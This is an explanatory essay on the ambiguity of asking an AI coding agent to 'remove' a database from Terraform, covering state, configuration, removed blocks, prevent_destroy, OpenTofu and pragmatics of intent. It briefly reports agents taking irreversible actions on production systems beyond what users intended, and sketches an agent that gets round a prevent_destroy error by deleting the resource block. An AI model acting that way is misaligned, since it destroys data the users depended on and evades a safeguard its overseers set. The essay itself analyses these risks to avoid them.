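# What an AI assistant should do when asked to remove, delete or clean up infrastructure

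## What can "remove the database from Terraform" mean?

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, databases and networks in text files, which a tool uses to create and change the live systems. Without it, an engineer creates a database by clicking through a cloud provider's web console or typing commands one at a time, often leaving no record for colleagues to read. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on cloud infrastructure code, says the practice brings software engineering habits to infrastructure, such as keeping every past version, reviewing changes before they take effect and testing them automatically.

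A request to "remove the database from Terraform" is ambiguous. It could mean removing the database's description in a file, Terraform's record of it, or the database itself, which runs in a data centre and holds data.

The examples here come from Terraform, a tool made by the company HashiCorp. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,975 pull requests to infrastructure code on the code-hosting site GitHub, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, and 291,804 of them involved Terraform. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main version of the code.)

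### Configuration, state and live resource

A Terraform configuration is a set of text files that declare which resources should exist. The declaration of a database, shortened here, might look like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "staging" {
  identifier     = "staging-db"
  engine         = "postgres"
  instance_class = "db.t3.medium"
}
```

The block gives the database's name, type and size. It doesn't list the steps for building the database, because Terraform's language is declarative. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that the files describe the desired end state and the tool works out the steps. The block doesn't contain the data either. The rows exist only in the live resource, the database that the cloud provider runs and bills for.

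Terraform's state records which live resource each block stands for. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server that is named "foo" in the configuration but that the cloud provider identifies only by an ID, i-abcd1234. The state file links the two. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and relied on tags, the labels that some providers let users attach to a resource. HashiCorp added the state file because some providers and some resources don't support tags. Terraform expects each live resource to match exactly one block. It ignores a database that somebody created by hand and that no state file lists.

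### Plan and apply

HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* describes how changes reach the live system in two steps. In the plan step, Terraform compares the configuration with the existing infrastructure and lists what it would create, update or destroy. In the apply step, it makes those changes, normally after a person has approved them.

Terraform also plans to destroy a live resource if the state lists it but the configuration has no block for it. HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* demonstrates this with an exercise. The learner moves the record of a running server into the state of another project, whose files do not mention that server, and then runs a plan. The plan lists the server for destruction because it "is not in configuration", although nobody asked for it to be destroyed. The learner then pastes the missing block into the file, and the next run finds nothing to change.

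Teams often hand both steps to a pipeline, a script that runs whenever the code changes. The one in HashiCorp's *Automate Terraform with GitHub Actions* makes a plan for every commit to a pull request and posts the number of resources to add, change and destroy as a comment for the reviewers. When someone merges the pull request into the main branch, the pipeline applies the configuration. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, offers the same behaviour as a setting named auto apply. According to HashiCorp's *Configure workspace VCS connections*, a run under manual apply waits for someone to confirm it, but with auto apply on, a push to the default branch starts a plan and an apply without a prompt for approval, so the merge is the last decision a person makes.

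### A request to an agent

In an AI coding agent, a language model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the turn ends (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent working in the developer's own terminal can therefore run Terraform like any other program there.

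HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* describes a connector that lets assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code read a team's Terraform data and explain a plan in ordinary language. Agents already write a good deal of infrastructure code. Barrak and colleagues found that agents wrote 8,057 of about 35,400 pull requests in May 2026, up from fewer than 100 per month before May 2025.

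Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "remove the staging database from Terraform". Staging is a copy of a system where a team tests changes before releasing them to customers. The database holds 200 GB of test data, and one other team also uses it. The company's pipeline applies merged changes automatically.

That arrangement is defensible. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* strongly recommends that people review plans for production systems, but accepts automatic approval in pre-production, which includes staging. When Terraform can make destructive changes, HashiCorp always recommends manual review "unless downtime is tolerated". A staging database may well meet that condition, since customers don't notice when it is down. But the condition covers only downtime, and recreating the database would not restore its 200 GB of data.

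Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it doesn't state the correct operation, object or scope. Here the object is clear enough, because the company has only one staging database, but the user could reasonably mean any of three operations by "remove".

### Stop managing, delete the code, or destroy

One possible meaning is that Terraform should stop managing the database, which involves dropping it from the state and the configuration but leaving the live resource running. The user would need this if the other team in the example were taking over the database and managing it with its own configuration or a different tool. The user's team would have to stop managing it so that the two teams' tools don't make conflicting changes, and the database would have to stay up throughout. HashiCorp says that removing a resource without destroying it lets users "hand off management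 responsibilities to another tool or team". *Remove and Import Resources*, a guide from the deployment software vendor Harness, describes the same situation with a server that must stay live while a new team takes over.

The user may instead want the agent to delete the code that declares the database. This is an ordinary request during a refactoring, when a team reorganises its code and wants the running system to stay as it is. For example, a team that is splitting a large configuration into several may have already copied the database's block into a new one and no longer need the old copy. Terraform should keep managing the database, but from the new configuration.

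When a user moves the database's block to another project, its record in the state has to move too, even though the user sees the move as a text edit. If the old state still lists the database after the block is gone, the next plan in the old project will propose to destroy it, for the same reason as in HashiCorp's exercise with the server.

The user may instead want the agent to destroy the database, which means deleting the live resource at the provider. Suppose the project has ended and the team will run no more tests, but it is still billed for the database every month. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* gives two reasons to destroy infrastructure a team no longer needs, lower costs and less exposure to security risks, and mentions short-lived build and test systems as typical candidates. An agent that only stopped managing the database would make things worse for this user. The database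 would keep running and costing money, but it would now be an orphaned resource, which no configuration or state tracks, so the team could not find it by reading its own files.

HashiCorp's documentation uses "remove" for opposite outcomes. *Remove a resource from state* explains how to take a resource out of Terraform's state while keeping the live resource. *Destroy a resource* lists "Remove a resource from the configuration" as a way to destroy one. An engineer who learned Terraform from these pages could correctly use the word in either sense.

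### What a wrong guess costs

Three users with different aims could therefore type the same sentence, and the results they want range from an edited text file to the permanent loss of a database. The possible mistakes also differ in severity. If the project has ended and the agent only stops managing the database, the company pays for an idle machine until somebody notices and deletes it. If the user meant a handover and the agent destroys the database, the 200 GB of data are lost unless a backup exists, and the other team finds out when its tests fail. HashiCorp notes that a team can apply the same files again after a destroy to create new instances, but a new database built from the block above would be empty.

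Even when the agent correctly understands that the user wants the database destroyed, the user may not know that another team depends on it. That team doesn't appear in the request or in the block's three lines of settings. Ji and colleagues document cases in which agents have already taken irreversible actions on production systems that went beyond what the user intended.

Deleting the code is the hardest of the three to judge from the agent's actions. An agent that deletes one block and opens a pull request has changed only text, which is easy to restore. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic says that actions on remote systems, including databases, have no such checkpoint. In the invented company, merging the pull request triggers an automatic apply, which acts on the remote database. A person who runs Terraform's destroy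 command by hand sees a prompt that includes the words "There is no undo" and has to type "yes" to continue. Automatic apply skips this prompt, and a reviewer who approves the deletion of a few lines may not have opened the plan.

It is uncertain how often agents' changes carry this risk. Barrak and colleagues used a language model to label the pull requests they collected, and it marked 27.9% of agents' removals as destroying or replacing a resource that holds data, or possibly doing so. They call the figure tentative because the sample they checked by hand contained only three such cases. The label also doesn't show whether the person making the request wanted the data gone, as someone closing down a project would. The model marked 15.2% of agents' refactorings the same way. If that figure holds up, it is more troubling, because Barrak and colleagues define a refactoring as a restructuring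 that does not change the deployed system.

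## What does each reading do to the live system?

What an apply does to the staging database depends on whether the configuration has a block for it and whether the state has a record of it. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules. If there is a block but no record, Terraform creates a new resource. If there is a record but no block, Terraform destroys the live resource. If there are both, Terraform updates the resource wherever it differs from the block, though some changes require Terraform to destroy and replace the resource. If there is neither, Terraform does nothing.

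An agent can "remove the staging database from Terraform" in several ways, which differ in whether the configuration block, the state record or the database itself remains. The table shows what remains immediately after each action and what the next apply does.

| Action | Configuration | State | Live database | Next apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the `resource` block | No block | Record stays | Still running | Destroys the database and drops the record |
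| `terraform state rm`, code kept | Block stays | No record | Still running | Tries to create a second database |
| `terraform state rm`, code deleted | No block | No record | Still running | Does nothing |
| `removed` block with `destroy = false` | `removed` block replaces `resource` block | Record stays | Still running | Drops the record and leaves the database running |
| `removed` block with `destroy = true` | `removed` block replaces `resource` block | Record stays | Still running | Destroys the database and drops the record |
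| `terraform destroy` on the database only | Block stays | No record | Gone, with its data | Creates a new, empty database |
| `terraform destroy` on everything | All blocks stay | No records | Gone, with everything else in the configuration | Creates everything again, with an empty database |

The edits to the configuration don't affect the database until a person or pipeline applies them. `terraform state rm` changes the state immediately, and `terraform destroy` deletes live resources as soon as the user confirms. Neither command produces a code change that colleagues could review.

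### Deleting the block

HashiCorp instructs users to destroy a single resource by deleting its block, deleting any references to it elsewhere in the configuration, and running an apply. An agent that treats the request as a text edit would make both deletions itself, and the example company's pipeline would then run the apply.

The agent opens a pull request that deletes the database's five-line block. The database keeps running until a colleague merges the pull request and the pipeline applies the change, which destroys it. Wherever a pipeline applies merged changes, deleting the code therefore destroys the resource after a delay, which may be only a few minutes.

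In a team without a pipeline, the delay is longer and harder to predict. The record stays in the state, so every plan includes destroying the database until somebody applies one. If a colleague ran an apply a week later to resize a web server, the same plan would also destroy the database, and the colleague would have to notice this to prevent it.

Restoring the five lines afterwards would only create an empty database called `staging-db`. A developer used to undoing mistakes by reverting a commit could easily take it for the old one until a test fails because the data is missing.

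Leftover references can accidentally delay the destruction. If an application server's block reads the database's network address from the deleted block, the configuration is no longer valid and Terraform reports an error. HashiCorp suggests using `terraform validate` to find such references. An agent that deletes them to clear the error is following HashiCorp's instructions, but it also removes the last thing stopping the apply.

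The wording of the request does little to protect the live resource. HashiCorp's *Resource Blocks*, part of the Terraform 1.9 documentation, says, "To remove a resource from Terraform, simply delete the resource block", then explains that Terraform will plan to destroy the live resource by default. The quoted instruction is almost word for word what the user typed, so an agent that looked the phrase up and followed the instruction would destroy the database. The page also explains how to keep the live resource, but only as something a reader may "sometimes" want.

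### Dropping the record from state

The command `terraform state rm aws_db_instance.staging` deletes Terraform's record of the database with resource type `aws_db_instance` and label `staging`. HashiCorp's *terraform state rm command* describes this as making Terraform "forget" the database, which continues to exist at the provider.

If the agent also deletes the block, it has fully carried out the first meaning, "stop managing". Terraform then has neither a block nor a record for the database, so later applies leave it alone. The database is an orphaned resource until the other team adds it to its own configuration.

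If the agent drops the record but keeps the block, the next apply tries to create a second database, because the block still declares a staging database and Terraform no longer has a record of one. HashiCorp warns that the next plan will include an action to create a new object, which may fail if its name conflicts with the existing one. OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, gives the same warning for its own version of the command.

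It would be better for the apply to fail than to succeed. The example block sets the name to `staging-db`, so a provider that requires unique names would reject the second database and the apply would stop with an error. The person who sees the error may have merged an unrelated change and not know why Terraform is trying to create a database. If the names don't clash, for instance because the block lets the provider choose one, the apply succeeds and the company pays for two databases. Other blocks that read the database's address from the configuration then get the new database's address, so an application could start using an empty database while the 200 GB of test data sit in the old one, which isn't recorded in any file.

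With a pipeline, even an agent that intends to do both halves can easily make this mistake. The state command takes effect immediately, but the block stays until someone merges a pull request. Any other merge in the meantime triggers an apply that tries to create the duplicate. Merging the deletion before running the command is worse, because the pipeline then destroys the database. The command has to run first, and nobody can apply anything until the deletion has merged.

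The command can also affect more resources than the user expects. HashiCorp's examples include `terraform state rm 'module.foo'`, which removes every resource in a module, a reusable group of blocks, from Terraform's state. The `-dry-run` option lists the matching resources without removing them from the state. It doesn't show what the next plan will do about them, so a dry run for the staging database would look the same whether or not Terraform was about to create a duplicate.

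### Removing through the configuration

Terraform 1.7 introduced a way to stop managing a resource by editing the configuration. The user replaces the database's `resource` block with a `removed` block:

```
removed {
  from = aws_db_instance.staging

  lifecycle {
    destroy = false
  }
}
```

When the pipeline applies a `removed` block with `destroy = false`, Terraform drops the database's record from state and leaves the database running. HashiCorp recommends this over `terraform state rm` as the safer method because the user can preview the result. One pull request removes both the resource block and the state record, so an unrelated merge can't create a duplicate or destroy the database in between.

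HashiCorp's *Terraform 1.7 adds test mocking and config-driven remove* lists several reasons for removing a resource from state without destroying it, including moving it between workspaces, tidying the state after a failed apply, and handling changes that somebody made by hand. Workspaces in HashiCorp's hosted service are separate projects that each have their own state. Harness gives an example of a manual change where somebody has already deleted a resource from the platform but the state still lists it. Terraform queries the provider for the resource, gets a "not found" error and can't finish its plan. A user who asks an agent to remove that resource wants the agent to correct an outdated record, since there is nothing left to destroy.

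In HashiCorp's *Request for testing*, a forum thread from late 2023 where users tried an early version of the block, the plan preview showed that a resource "will no longer be managed by Terraform, but will not be destroyed". Below this was a warning that the user would have to import the resource to manage it again. Importing creates a new record for a live resource. A HashiCorp developer noted in the thread that importing often loses information, because the provider stores the resource's data but not what Terraform had recorded about it.

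The first version of the preview listed every attribute of the resource with a minus sign and the value `null`, much as Terraform does for a resource it is about to destroy. The same developer said this looked too much like destruction, and a colleague agreed to show the resource as unchanged instead.

The plan's summary line still didn't show removals from the state. It read "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", because nothing would change at the provider. A tester proposed a second line for changes to the state, such as "1 to remove", but HashiCorp replied that the existing text is hard to change because other software depends on it. If a team's pipeline posts only the counts on each pull request, a reviewer can see that the database will survive, but not that Terraform will stop tracking it. *Removing a Resource from the Terraform State Using the "removed" block*, a support guide from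 HashiCorp's parent company, IBM, suggests checking afterwards with `terraform state list`, which prints everything Terraform still tracks.

The block also helps when the user only wants to delete the code because the team has moved it to another project. The old project gets a `removed` block with `destroy = false`, and the new one gets the database's `resource` block and an `import` block, which creates the new record. The tester tried a similar pairing inside one configuration to move a store of container images from one resource type to another. The plan showed one resource to import, one to change and none to destroy, and the apply succeeded. Another participant in the thread intended to use the pairing to split large workspaces into smaller ones.

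A `removed` block cannot single out one of several resources that share a declaration, because HashiCorp does not allow an index such as `[1]` in its address. If one `resource` block declares three identical databases, the `removed` block has to cover all three. `terraform state rm` does accept an index, but the `resource` block would still declare three databases, so the next apply would try to create a new one in place of the forgotten one.

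### One flag between keeping and destroying

If the agent writes `destroy = true` in the same `removed` block, the next apply destroys the database. When the tester tried this, the plan listed the resource for destruction with the reason "not in configuration", which also appears when somebody only deletes a block. A HashiCorp developer confirmed that, at that stage, using a `removed` block with `destroy = true` had the same effect as just deleting the `resource` block.

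A `resource` block can contain a provisioner, a command that Terraform runs at a certain point, such as just before it destroys the resource. If somebody deletes the whole block, the command is deleted too and never runs. A `removed` block with `destroy = true` can now hold the command instead. If a team relies on such a command to save the staging data elsewhere, the data would be lost if an agent only deleted the `resource` block, but not if the agent replaced it with a `removed` block containing the command.

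HashiCorp's *removed block reference* shows how easily a reader could mistake one use for the other. It first describes the block as a way to remove a resource from state "without changing the underlying infrastructure". Later, under the `destroy` setting, it says the default is to remove the resource from state and destroy it.

HashiCorp's documentation and code also differ on whether the setting can be left out. The documentation for version 1.9, the reference and IBM's guide (last modified in March 2026) all describe the `lifecycle` part of the block as required. However, the source code of Terraform 1.13.3 includes a test of a `removed` block with no `lifecycle` part, which passes only if Terraform accepts the block and reads it as `destroy = true`. A comment above the test reads "Unspecified behaviour". The test covers only how Terraform reads the file, not a complete apply, but it suggests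 that a `removed` block with no `lifecycle` part destroys the resource, at least in that version.

A user could run into this by following published instructions. Harness's guide gives a `removed` block containing only the server's address for a team handing a live server to another team, and says the block ensures that Terraform no longer tracks the server. If Terraform reads a bare block the way the test expects, the next apply would destroy the server the guide is meant to keep running. The guide does say that `destroy = false` is required and that Terraform will otherwise attempt a deletion, but only later on the page, in the passage about resources that no longer exist. An agent that copied only the first example would miss that requirement. The plan would still show one resource to destroy, so someone who read it could notice the problem before applying it.

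Some users in the forum thread disliked this design from the start. One asked why he had to write `destroy = false` when that was the main reason to use the block, since anyone who wanted the resource destroyed would just delete its code. Another argued that a `removed` block should never be able to delete anything, just as an `import` block can never create anything.

A HashiCorp developer defended the design by describing the block as a record that something used to be in the configuration, with instructions for what Terraform should do if it still exists. He argued that the settings should therefore have the same defaults as in a `resource` block, where destruction is normal. He also thought that an engineer who inherits the code would understand `destroy = false` at a glance but would have to guess what an empty `removed` block means. He considered removing something without destroying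 it rare and for advanced users, though he gave no figures, and concluded that it didn't need a short form. One user replied, also without figures, that it was rare only because the existing tools made it difficult.

The argument about clarity is persuasive as long as the flag is there, since readers can tell from the flag, but not from the word "removed", whether the database survives. But that is also a reason to reject a block without the flag, and Terraform 1.13.3 apparently accepts such a block and interprets it as an instruction to destroy.

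### Destroying directly

An agent that takes "remove" to mean destroy can run `terraform destroy -target aws_db_instance.staging`. Terraform deletes the database and its entry in the state, but leaves the block in the configuration. In the example company, the next merge would create a new, empty database, and the monthly bill would continue unless somebody also deleted the block. Deleting the block and letting the pipeline apply the change is enough by itself to delete the database and stop the bill, and it leaves a pull request as a record.

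The `-target` option can destroy more than the chosen resource. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* says that it destroys the resource "and its dependencies". The documentation for the much older version 0.12 says nearly the opposite, that it also destroys any resources that depend on the target. For the staging database, the newer wording would seem to include the network it runs in, and the older wording an application server whose block reads the database's address. The older account makes more sense, because a server that needs the database can't work without it, while the network can. Guessing wrong could be harmful, and running `terraform plan -destroy` with the same target lists what would be destroyed without deleting anything.

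Without a target, `terraform destroy` deletes everything that the configuration in the current directory manages. If the staging database shares a configuration with the web servers and the network, the command deletes them all. HashiCorp says that users will not typically want to do this to long-lived objects in production, and recommends the command for temporary development systems, where it can "conveniently clean up all of those temporary objects". "Clean up" is as ambiguous as "remove", because HashiCorp's announcement of the `removed` block also uses "cleaning up state" to mean dropping records without changing live resources.

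`terraform destroy` is shorthand for `terraform apply -destroy`, but unlike an ordinary apply, it doesn't accept a saved plan. If a colleague approves a list of resources in the morning, the command will work out a new list when the agent runs it in the afternoon. Terraform still prompts for a "yes" first, but according to the documentation for version 0.12, `-auto-approve` skips the prompt.

### Protection that goes when the block goes

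If a database's `resource` block has `prevent_destroy = true` under `lifecycle`, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database and returns an error. This blocks `terraform destroy`, with or without a target, and any change that would force Terraform to replace the database. HashiCorp suggests the setting to prevent accidents with resources that are costly to reproduce, but advises using it sparingly because it makes some legitimate changes impossible.

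`prevent_destroy` does not protect the database if its resource block is deleted. Apart from one unrelated setting, Terraform doesn't save `lifecycle` settings in the state, so only the database's record remains there. HashiCorp confirms that the next apply destroys the live resource even if `prevent_destroy` was on. A `removed` block can't include `prevent_destroy` either, because the only `lifecycle` setting it supports is `destroy`.

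Suppose the agent first tries `terraform destroy` on the staging database and gets the `prevent_destroy` error. It could then delete the resource block instead, perhaps believing this is gentler, and the pipeline would destroy the database without an error. The pull request would show `prevent_destroy = true` among the deleted lines, which should make a reviewer stop. A cloud provider's own deletion protection would still apply after the block is deleted, because the provider enforces it.

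The HashiCorp developer in the forum thread called the underlying behaviour a design flaw. Removing a resource from the configuration removes both the statement that the resource should exist and the instructions Terraform needs to destroy it properly. The `removed` block was a first step towards fixing this. Terraform 1.16, which HashiCorp (2026) released on 26 August, took another step by allowing `destroy = false` in an ordinary `resource` block.

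It is unclear whether this new setting still applies once the block is deleted. The release notes say only that it prevents a resource from being destroyed. HashiCorp has said that Terraform doesn't save such rules in the state, which would imply that the setting is lost with the block, but that statement names only `prevent_destroy` and may be older than the new setting. Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also lists two fixes to how Terraform handles the setting, one in September and one in November. An agent about to delete a database's block should not count on the setting to save the database. The plan will show whether Terraform would destroy it.

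### The same words in OpenTofu and Terraform Stacks

OpenTofu shares much of Terraform's language, so the staging database's block would look the same in both. By default, deleting the block also has the same effect in both. OpenTofu's *Resource Blocks* says that removing a `resource` block leads to the resource's destruction, and `prevent_destroy` can't stop this in either tool because it is deleted with the block.

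OpenTofu and Terraform differ over `destroy = false` in a `resource` block, which OpenTofu added in version 1.12 in May 2026, three months before Terraform. According to OpenTofu's *Resource Behavior*, the tool saves this setting in the state. If the team has applied it to the staging database and an agent later deletes the whole block, OpenTofu stops tracking the database but leaves it running. If the agent deletes only the line `destroy = false`, the protection ends, and deleting the block after that destroys the database.

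`tofu destroy`, OpenTofu's equivalent of `terraform destroy`, stops tracking a database with this setting but leaves it running, and deletes the rest. It then exits with an error code so that a script can detect that something was left behind. If a change forces OpenTofu to replace the database, it creates the new one and stops tracking the old one, which keeps running and costing money. A user who wanted the staging database gone is left with an orphaned resource, but can override the setting with a `removed` block that contains `destroy = true`.

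OpenTofu's `removed` block has a separate history from Terraform's. OpenTofu's *Source Code Origination* (2024) describes the Terraform feature as "similarly named, but functionally different". The two have since become more alike, and both now accept `destroy = true` and `destroy = false`. OpenTofu doesn't require the `lifecycle` part but prints a warning if it is missing. Its documentation doesn't state outright what a bare block does. The general description of an apply states that OpenTofu forgets a resource that a `removed` block refers to, without mentioning `destroy`, which suggests that a bare block leaves the database running. If so, the same three lines of code would keep the database in OpenTofu and destroy it in Terraform 1.13.3.

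HashiCorp gives "remove" another meaning in Terraform Stacks, a feature for deploying several configurations together as components. To take a component out of a Stack, the user writes a `removed` block, which HashiCorp says tells Terraform to destroy the resources the component manages. If the company ran its staging database as a Stack component, an agent that wrote a `removed` block to hand the database over to the other team would delete the database instead.

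## Which clues show what the requester means?

An agent that knows exactly what each Terraform command does still has to work out which result the user wants, because "remove" and "the staging database" are both imprecise. People deal with such imprecision every day, and linguists and philosophers have described how.

### One name for three things

Metonymy is the use of one thing's name for another thing connected with it. A waiter who tells a colleague that the ham sandwich is at table 20 means the customer who ordered it. Nunberg (1979), in *The Non-Uniqueness of Semantic Solutions*, treats this as deferred reference, in which a speaker refers to one thing by naming, describing or pointing at another. The waiter could also point at the sandwich and say "He is sitting at table 20." A pointing gesture has no dictionary meanings, so Nunberg concludes that the hearer identifies the customer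 by reasoning about sandwiches and customers, not by choosing between two meanings of a word.

Nunberg's term for the connection the hearer settles on is the "referring function". In the waiter's case it leads from a dish to the person who ordered it. The rest of the sentence limits the choice, so "window" means a pane of glass in "broken window" but an opening in a wall in "boarded-up window". The topic also limits it. When two people are discussing authors and one points at a book and says "he is popular", the speaker probably means the writer, not the illustrator. If several candidates remain, Nunberg expects the hearer to pick the one that is easiest to identify. Somebody who points at a sports car and says "he is a friend of mine" more likely means its designer than the mechanic who usually repairs it.

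In Terraform, a configuration block declares the database and a state record links that block to the running database, so people use the same name for all three. The rest of the sentence often shows which one they mean. "The staging database is slow" must refer to the running database, and "the staging database is at the bottom of the file" to the block. But "remove the staging database" could equally refer to the block, the record or the running database.

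Nunberg also argues that if the speaker could mean the thing named, the hearer should look no further. Under that rule, the request would refer to the machine, provided that "the staging database" is primarily the name of a machine. The words "from Terraform" weaken this reading, because the machine is in a data centre and only its configuration block and state record are in Terraform.

Not every name has one basic meaning to use as a default. Nunberg imagines a set of poems and a computer program that share the name "Fungoids". He would say the name belongs to the poems if the program only stores them, but to the program if it composes them by its own rules. A Terraform block is somewhere between these cases, since it sets the database's type and size but not the rows inside. An engineer who maintains the settings and a tester who loaded the data could reasonably mean different things by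 "the staging database".

Speakers can even change what they are referring to in mid-sentence. In another of Nunberg's examples, somebody broke a window so many times that "it had to be boarded up", where "the window" is the glass and "it" is the opening. A user who types "take the staging database out of main.tf, it costs too much" does the same, since "the staging database" is the block in the file and "it" is the machine the provider charges for. An agent that went only by the file name would miss that the user is complaining about the machine.

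### Which object and which operation

Even when an assistant knows which resource a user means, it may not know what the user wants done to it. A user who clearly means the running database may want Terraform to stop managing it, may want it switched off with its data kept, or may want it destroyed. The University of Cambridge's guide for its engineers, *How to delete all resources for the product*, describes two options for staff who are closing down a product with projects on the code-hosting platform GitLab. They can delete the projects, which is irreversible, or archive each one by setting `archived = true`. They can restore an archived project later by reverting that change and applying the configuration again.

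Even when the operation is clear, the request may also leave doubt about which object the user means. Suppose the user has the configuration file open and types "delete it for good". The user almost certainly wants something erased, but "it" could mean the block on the screen, which the team has already copied elsewhere, or the database that the block declares. If the user means the block, the agent has to make sure that the next apply doesn't also destroy the database.

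A file name or a mention of the bill helps to identify the object, while "for now", "until the release" and "permanently" help to show what the requester wants done to it. A request can give plenty of detail about one and none about the other, and an agent could easily mistake it for a complete instruction.

### What the user leaves unsaid

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that people who hear "Could you close the door?" usually close it instead of answering "yes". They infer a request from a sentence that is literally a question about ability. The request is a conversational implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying and a hearer can work out.

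In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explains how hearers work out what a speaker means. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which means giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more, and being truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, they infer what the speaker must have in mind for it to be cooperative. Grice extends these expectations to actions. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Similarly, an agent that is asked to delete a staging database and also deletes its network has done more than the requester expects.

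According to Grice, a hearer works out what a speaker means from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both people share all of this and know that they do. A user and an agent often don't share all of it. The agent may have read the pipeline's script and know that a merge triggers an apply, while the user has forgotten. The user may know from yesterday's meeting that the project has ended, and assume that the agent knows too. A colleague who was at that meeting could safely infer what "remove" means, but the agent would be guessing.

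One of Grice's examples resembles the request about the database. A man who is asked where a friend lives answers "Somewhere in the South of France". He knows that this is too vague to be useful, so the listener infers that he doesn't know the town. A user who types "remove" without saying what should happen to the data may likewise not know that there is a choice to make, or may think the answer is obvious. Grice accepts that when several explanations fit a remark equally well, what the speaker implies is just as indefinite, so careful reading won't produce one correct answer.

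Grice also notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. For example, a requester could say "remove the staging database from Terraform, but leave it running" or "remove the staging database from Terraform, and make sure the data is gone". Neither addition contradicts the request, so the words "remove the staging database from Terraform" don't specify whether to delete the database.

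### Does "from Terraform" always mean stop managing?

An agent could try to avoid this inference by following a literal rule and removing a resource only from the place named in the request. If asked to remove a database "from Terraform", the agent would take it out of Terraform and keep the live database running.

Published usage gives the rule some support. The introduction to HashiCorp's tutorial on state describes a reader who wants to remove a resource "from your project" without destroying the real one, and a guide on HashiCorp's support site uses "removing" in the same sense. Grice's reasoning supports the rule too. He compares a reviewer who writes that a singer sang "Home Sweet Home" with one who writes that she produced a series of sounds closely matching the score. Readers of the longer version assume something was wrong with the singing, because otherwise the reviewer would have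 written "sang". Similarly, a user who only wanted the database gone could have typed "delete the staging database". A good explanation for adding "from Terraform" is that the user wants to keep the database but stop managing it with Terraform.

The rule works best in a team that uses several tools. If Terraform manages some of the team's databases and a colleague's scripts manage others, moving one out of Terraform is an ordinary request, and an agent that destroyed the database would have ignored the part of the request that mentions Terraform.

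It fails for a user who normally deletes things through Terraform. If nobody in the team ever opens the provider's web console, "from Terraform" specifies where to make the change, and the user expects the live resource to disappear. Engineers at the University of Cambridge work this way when they delete a CI runner, a machine that runs automated jobs such as tests. They remove its entry from a list in the Terraform code, merge the change and apply it, and the university's suggested commit message begins "Delete CI runner". The software company Sourcegraph uses the word "remove" for this kind of deletion. In its *Deleting a managed instance*, an engineer removes a customer's Google Cloud project by deleting the customer's variable from a Terraform file and running an apply.

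Terraform users have long treated removing a resource from the code as a way to destroy it. In *Exclude resource from being destroyed*, Cadariu (2016) asked a Terraform mailing list how to destroy an environment but keep its network. Another user told him to comment out everything he didn't want and run `terraform apply`. HashiCorp's documentation for version 1.9 also uses "remove a resource from Terraform" for an edit that destroys the resource by default.

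These pages show that both usages exist, but not how common each one is. The HashiCorp developer's opinion that removing without destroying is "rare" was about the operation, not the phrase. Few users may ever want to stop managing a resource without destroying it, but those few may be the most likely to say "from Terraform". The phrase is therefore some evidence for keeping the database, but a ticket or a team's habits can easily outweigh it.

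### Eight ways of asking

Other phrasings suggest one meaning more clearly, but a single fact about the team can reverse the meaning of any of them. For example, "Drop it from the repo" sounds like a request to edit text. But in one procedure at Gruntwork, a company that sells ready-made infrastructure code, engineers delete a module's folder from the repository, and the pipeline then plans the destruction of everything in that module.

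In the table, X is the staging database. No source measures what users mean by these phrases, so the readings are analysis, not findings. Published usage supports some of them, as cited in the table.

| Request | Likeliest reading | Clue that supports it | Fact that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove X from Terraform" | Stop managing, by a small margin | "From Terraform" names what X should leave | The team deletes everything through Terraform, as Sourcegraph does with customers' projects |
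| "Delete X" | Destroy | The user names the database and mentions no file | The team is splitting the configuration, and the new part already has X's block |
| "Drop X from the repo" | Delete the code | A repository contains text, not machines | The pipeline destroys what leaves the repository, as at Gruntwork, and the user is counting on that |
| "Tear down X" | Destroy | Sourcegraph links the removal of a customer's project to a "tear-down" ticket | The team rebuilds X every morning, so the block has to stay |
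| "We no longer need X" | Destroy | HashiCorp presents destroying as the treatment for resources "that you no longer need" | "We" is one team, and another team still uses X |
| "Get X out of this module" | Move the code and keep managing X | "This module" suggests that X belongs in a different one | No other module is going to receive X, and the project has ended |
| "Hand X over to the data team" | Stop managing | Harness gives a change of team as a reason to keep a resource live | Both teams use the same configuration, so only the listed owner changes |
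| "Shut X down" | Switch off and keep the data | People usually expect to be able to restart what they shut down | The ticket gives a date for erasing the data |

"We no longer need X" is less safe to act on than it looks, because it describes the team's needs and leaves the hearer to infer the request. Even if the user wants X destroyed, the phrase doesn't show that it should happen today. HashiCorp's *Decommission infrastructure resources* describes a gradual process in which the team works out what depends on the unneeded infrastructure, tells the people affected, backs up the data and redirects traffic before destroying anything. An agent that skipped these steps would be doing the wrong thing even though it had understood the user's goal.

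"Tear down X" can be misread in a different way. If the team destroys its staging systems every evening to save money and recreates them in the morning, the user wants the running database destroyed but the code that defines it kept. If the agent also deleted that code to be thorough, the team would have no staging database the next day.

### Ranking the clues outside the sentence

Most of the facts that would show an interpretation is wrong lie outside the request. The most useful is the user's stated purpose, because it describes the result the user wants, while the request may describe only a step towards it. If the user is handing over a database, for example, Terraform should stop managing it, but if they are refactoring, Terraform should keep managing it.

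Knowing that the user wants to save money is less decisive. It rules out merely removing the database from Terraform, because the database costs the same whether or not Terraform manages it. But switching off the machine and destroying it would both cut the bill, so the agent can tell that the user means the machine itself, though not which of the two they want.

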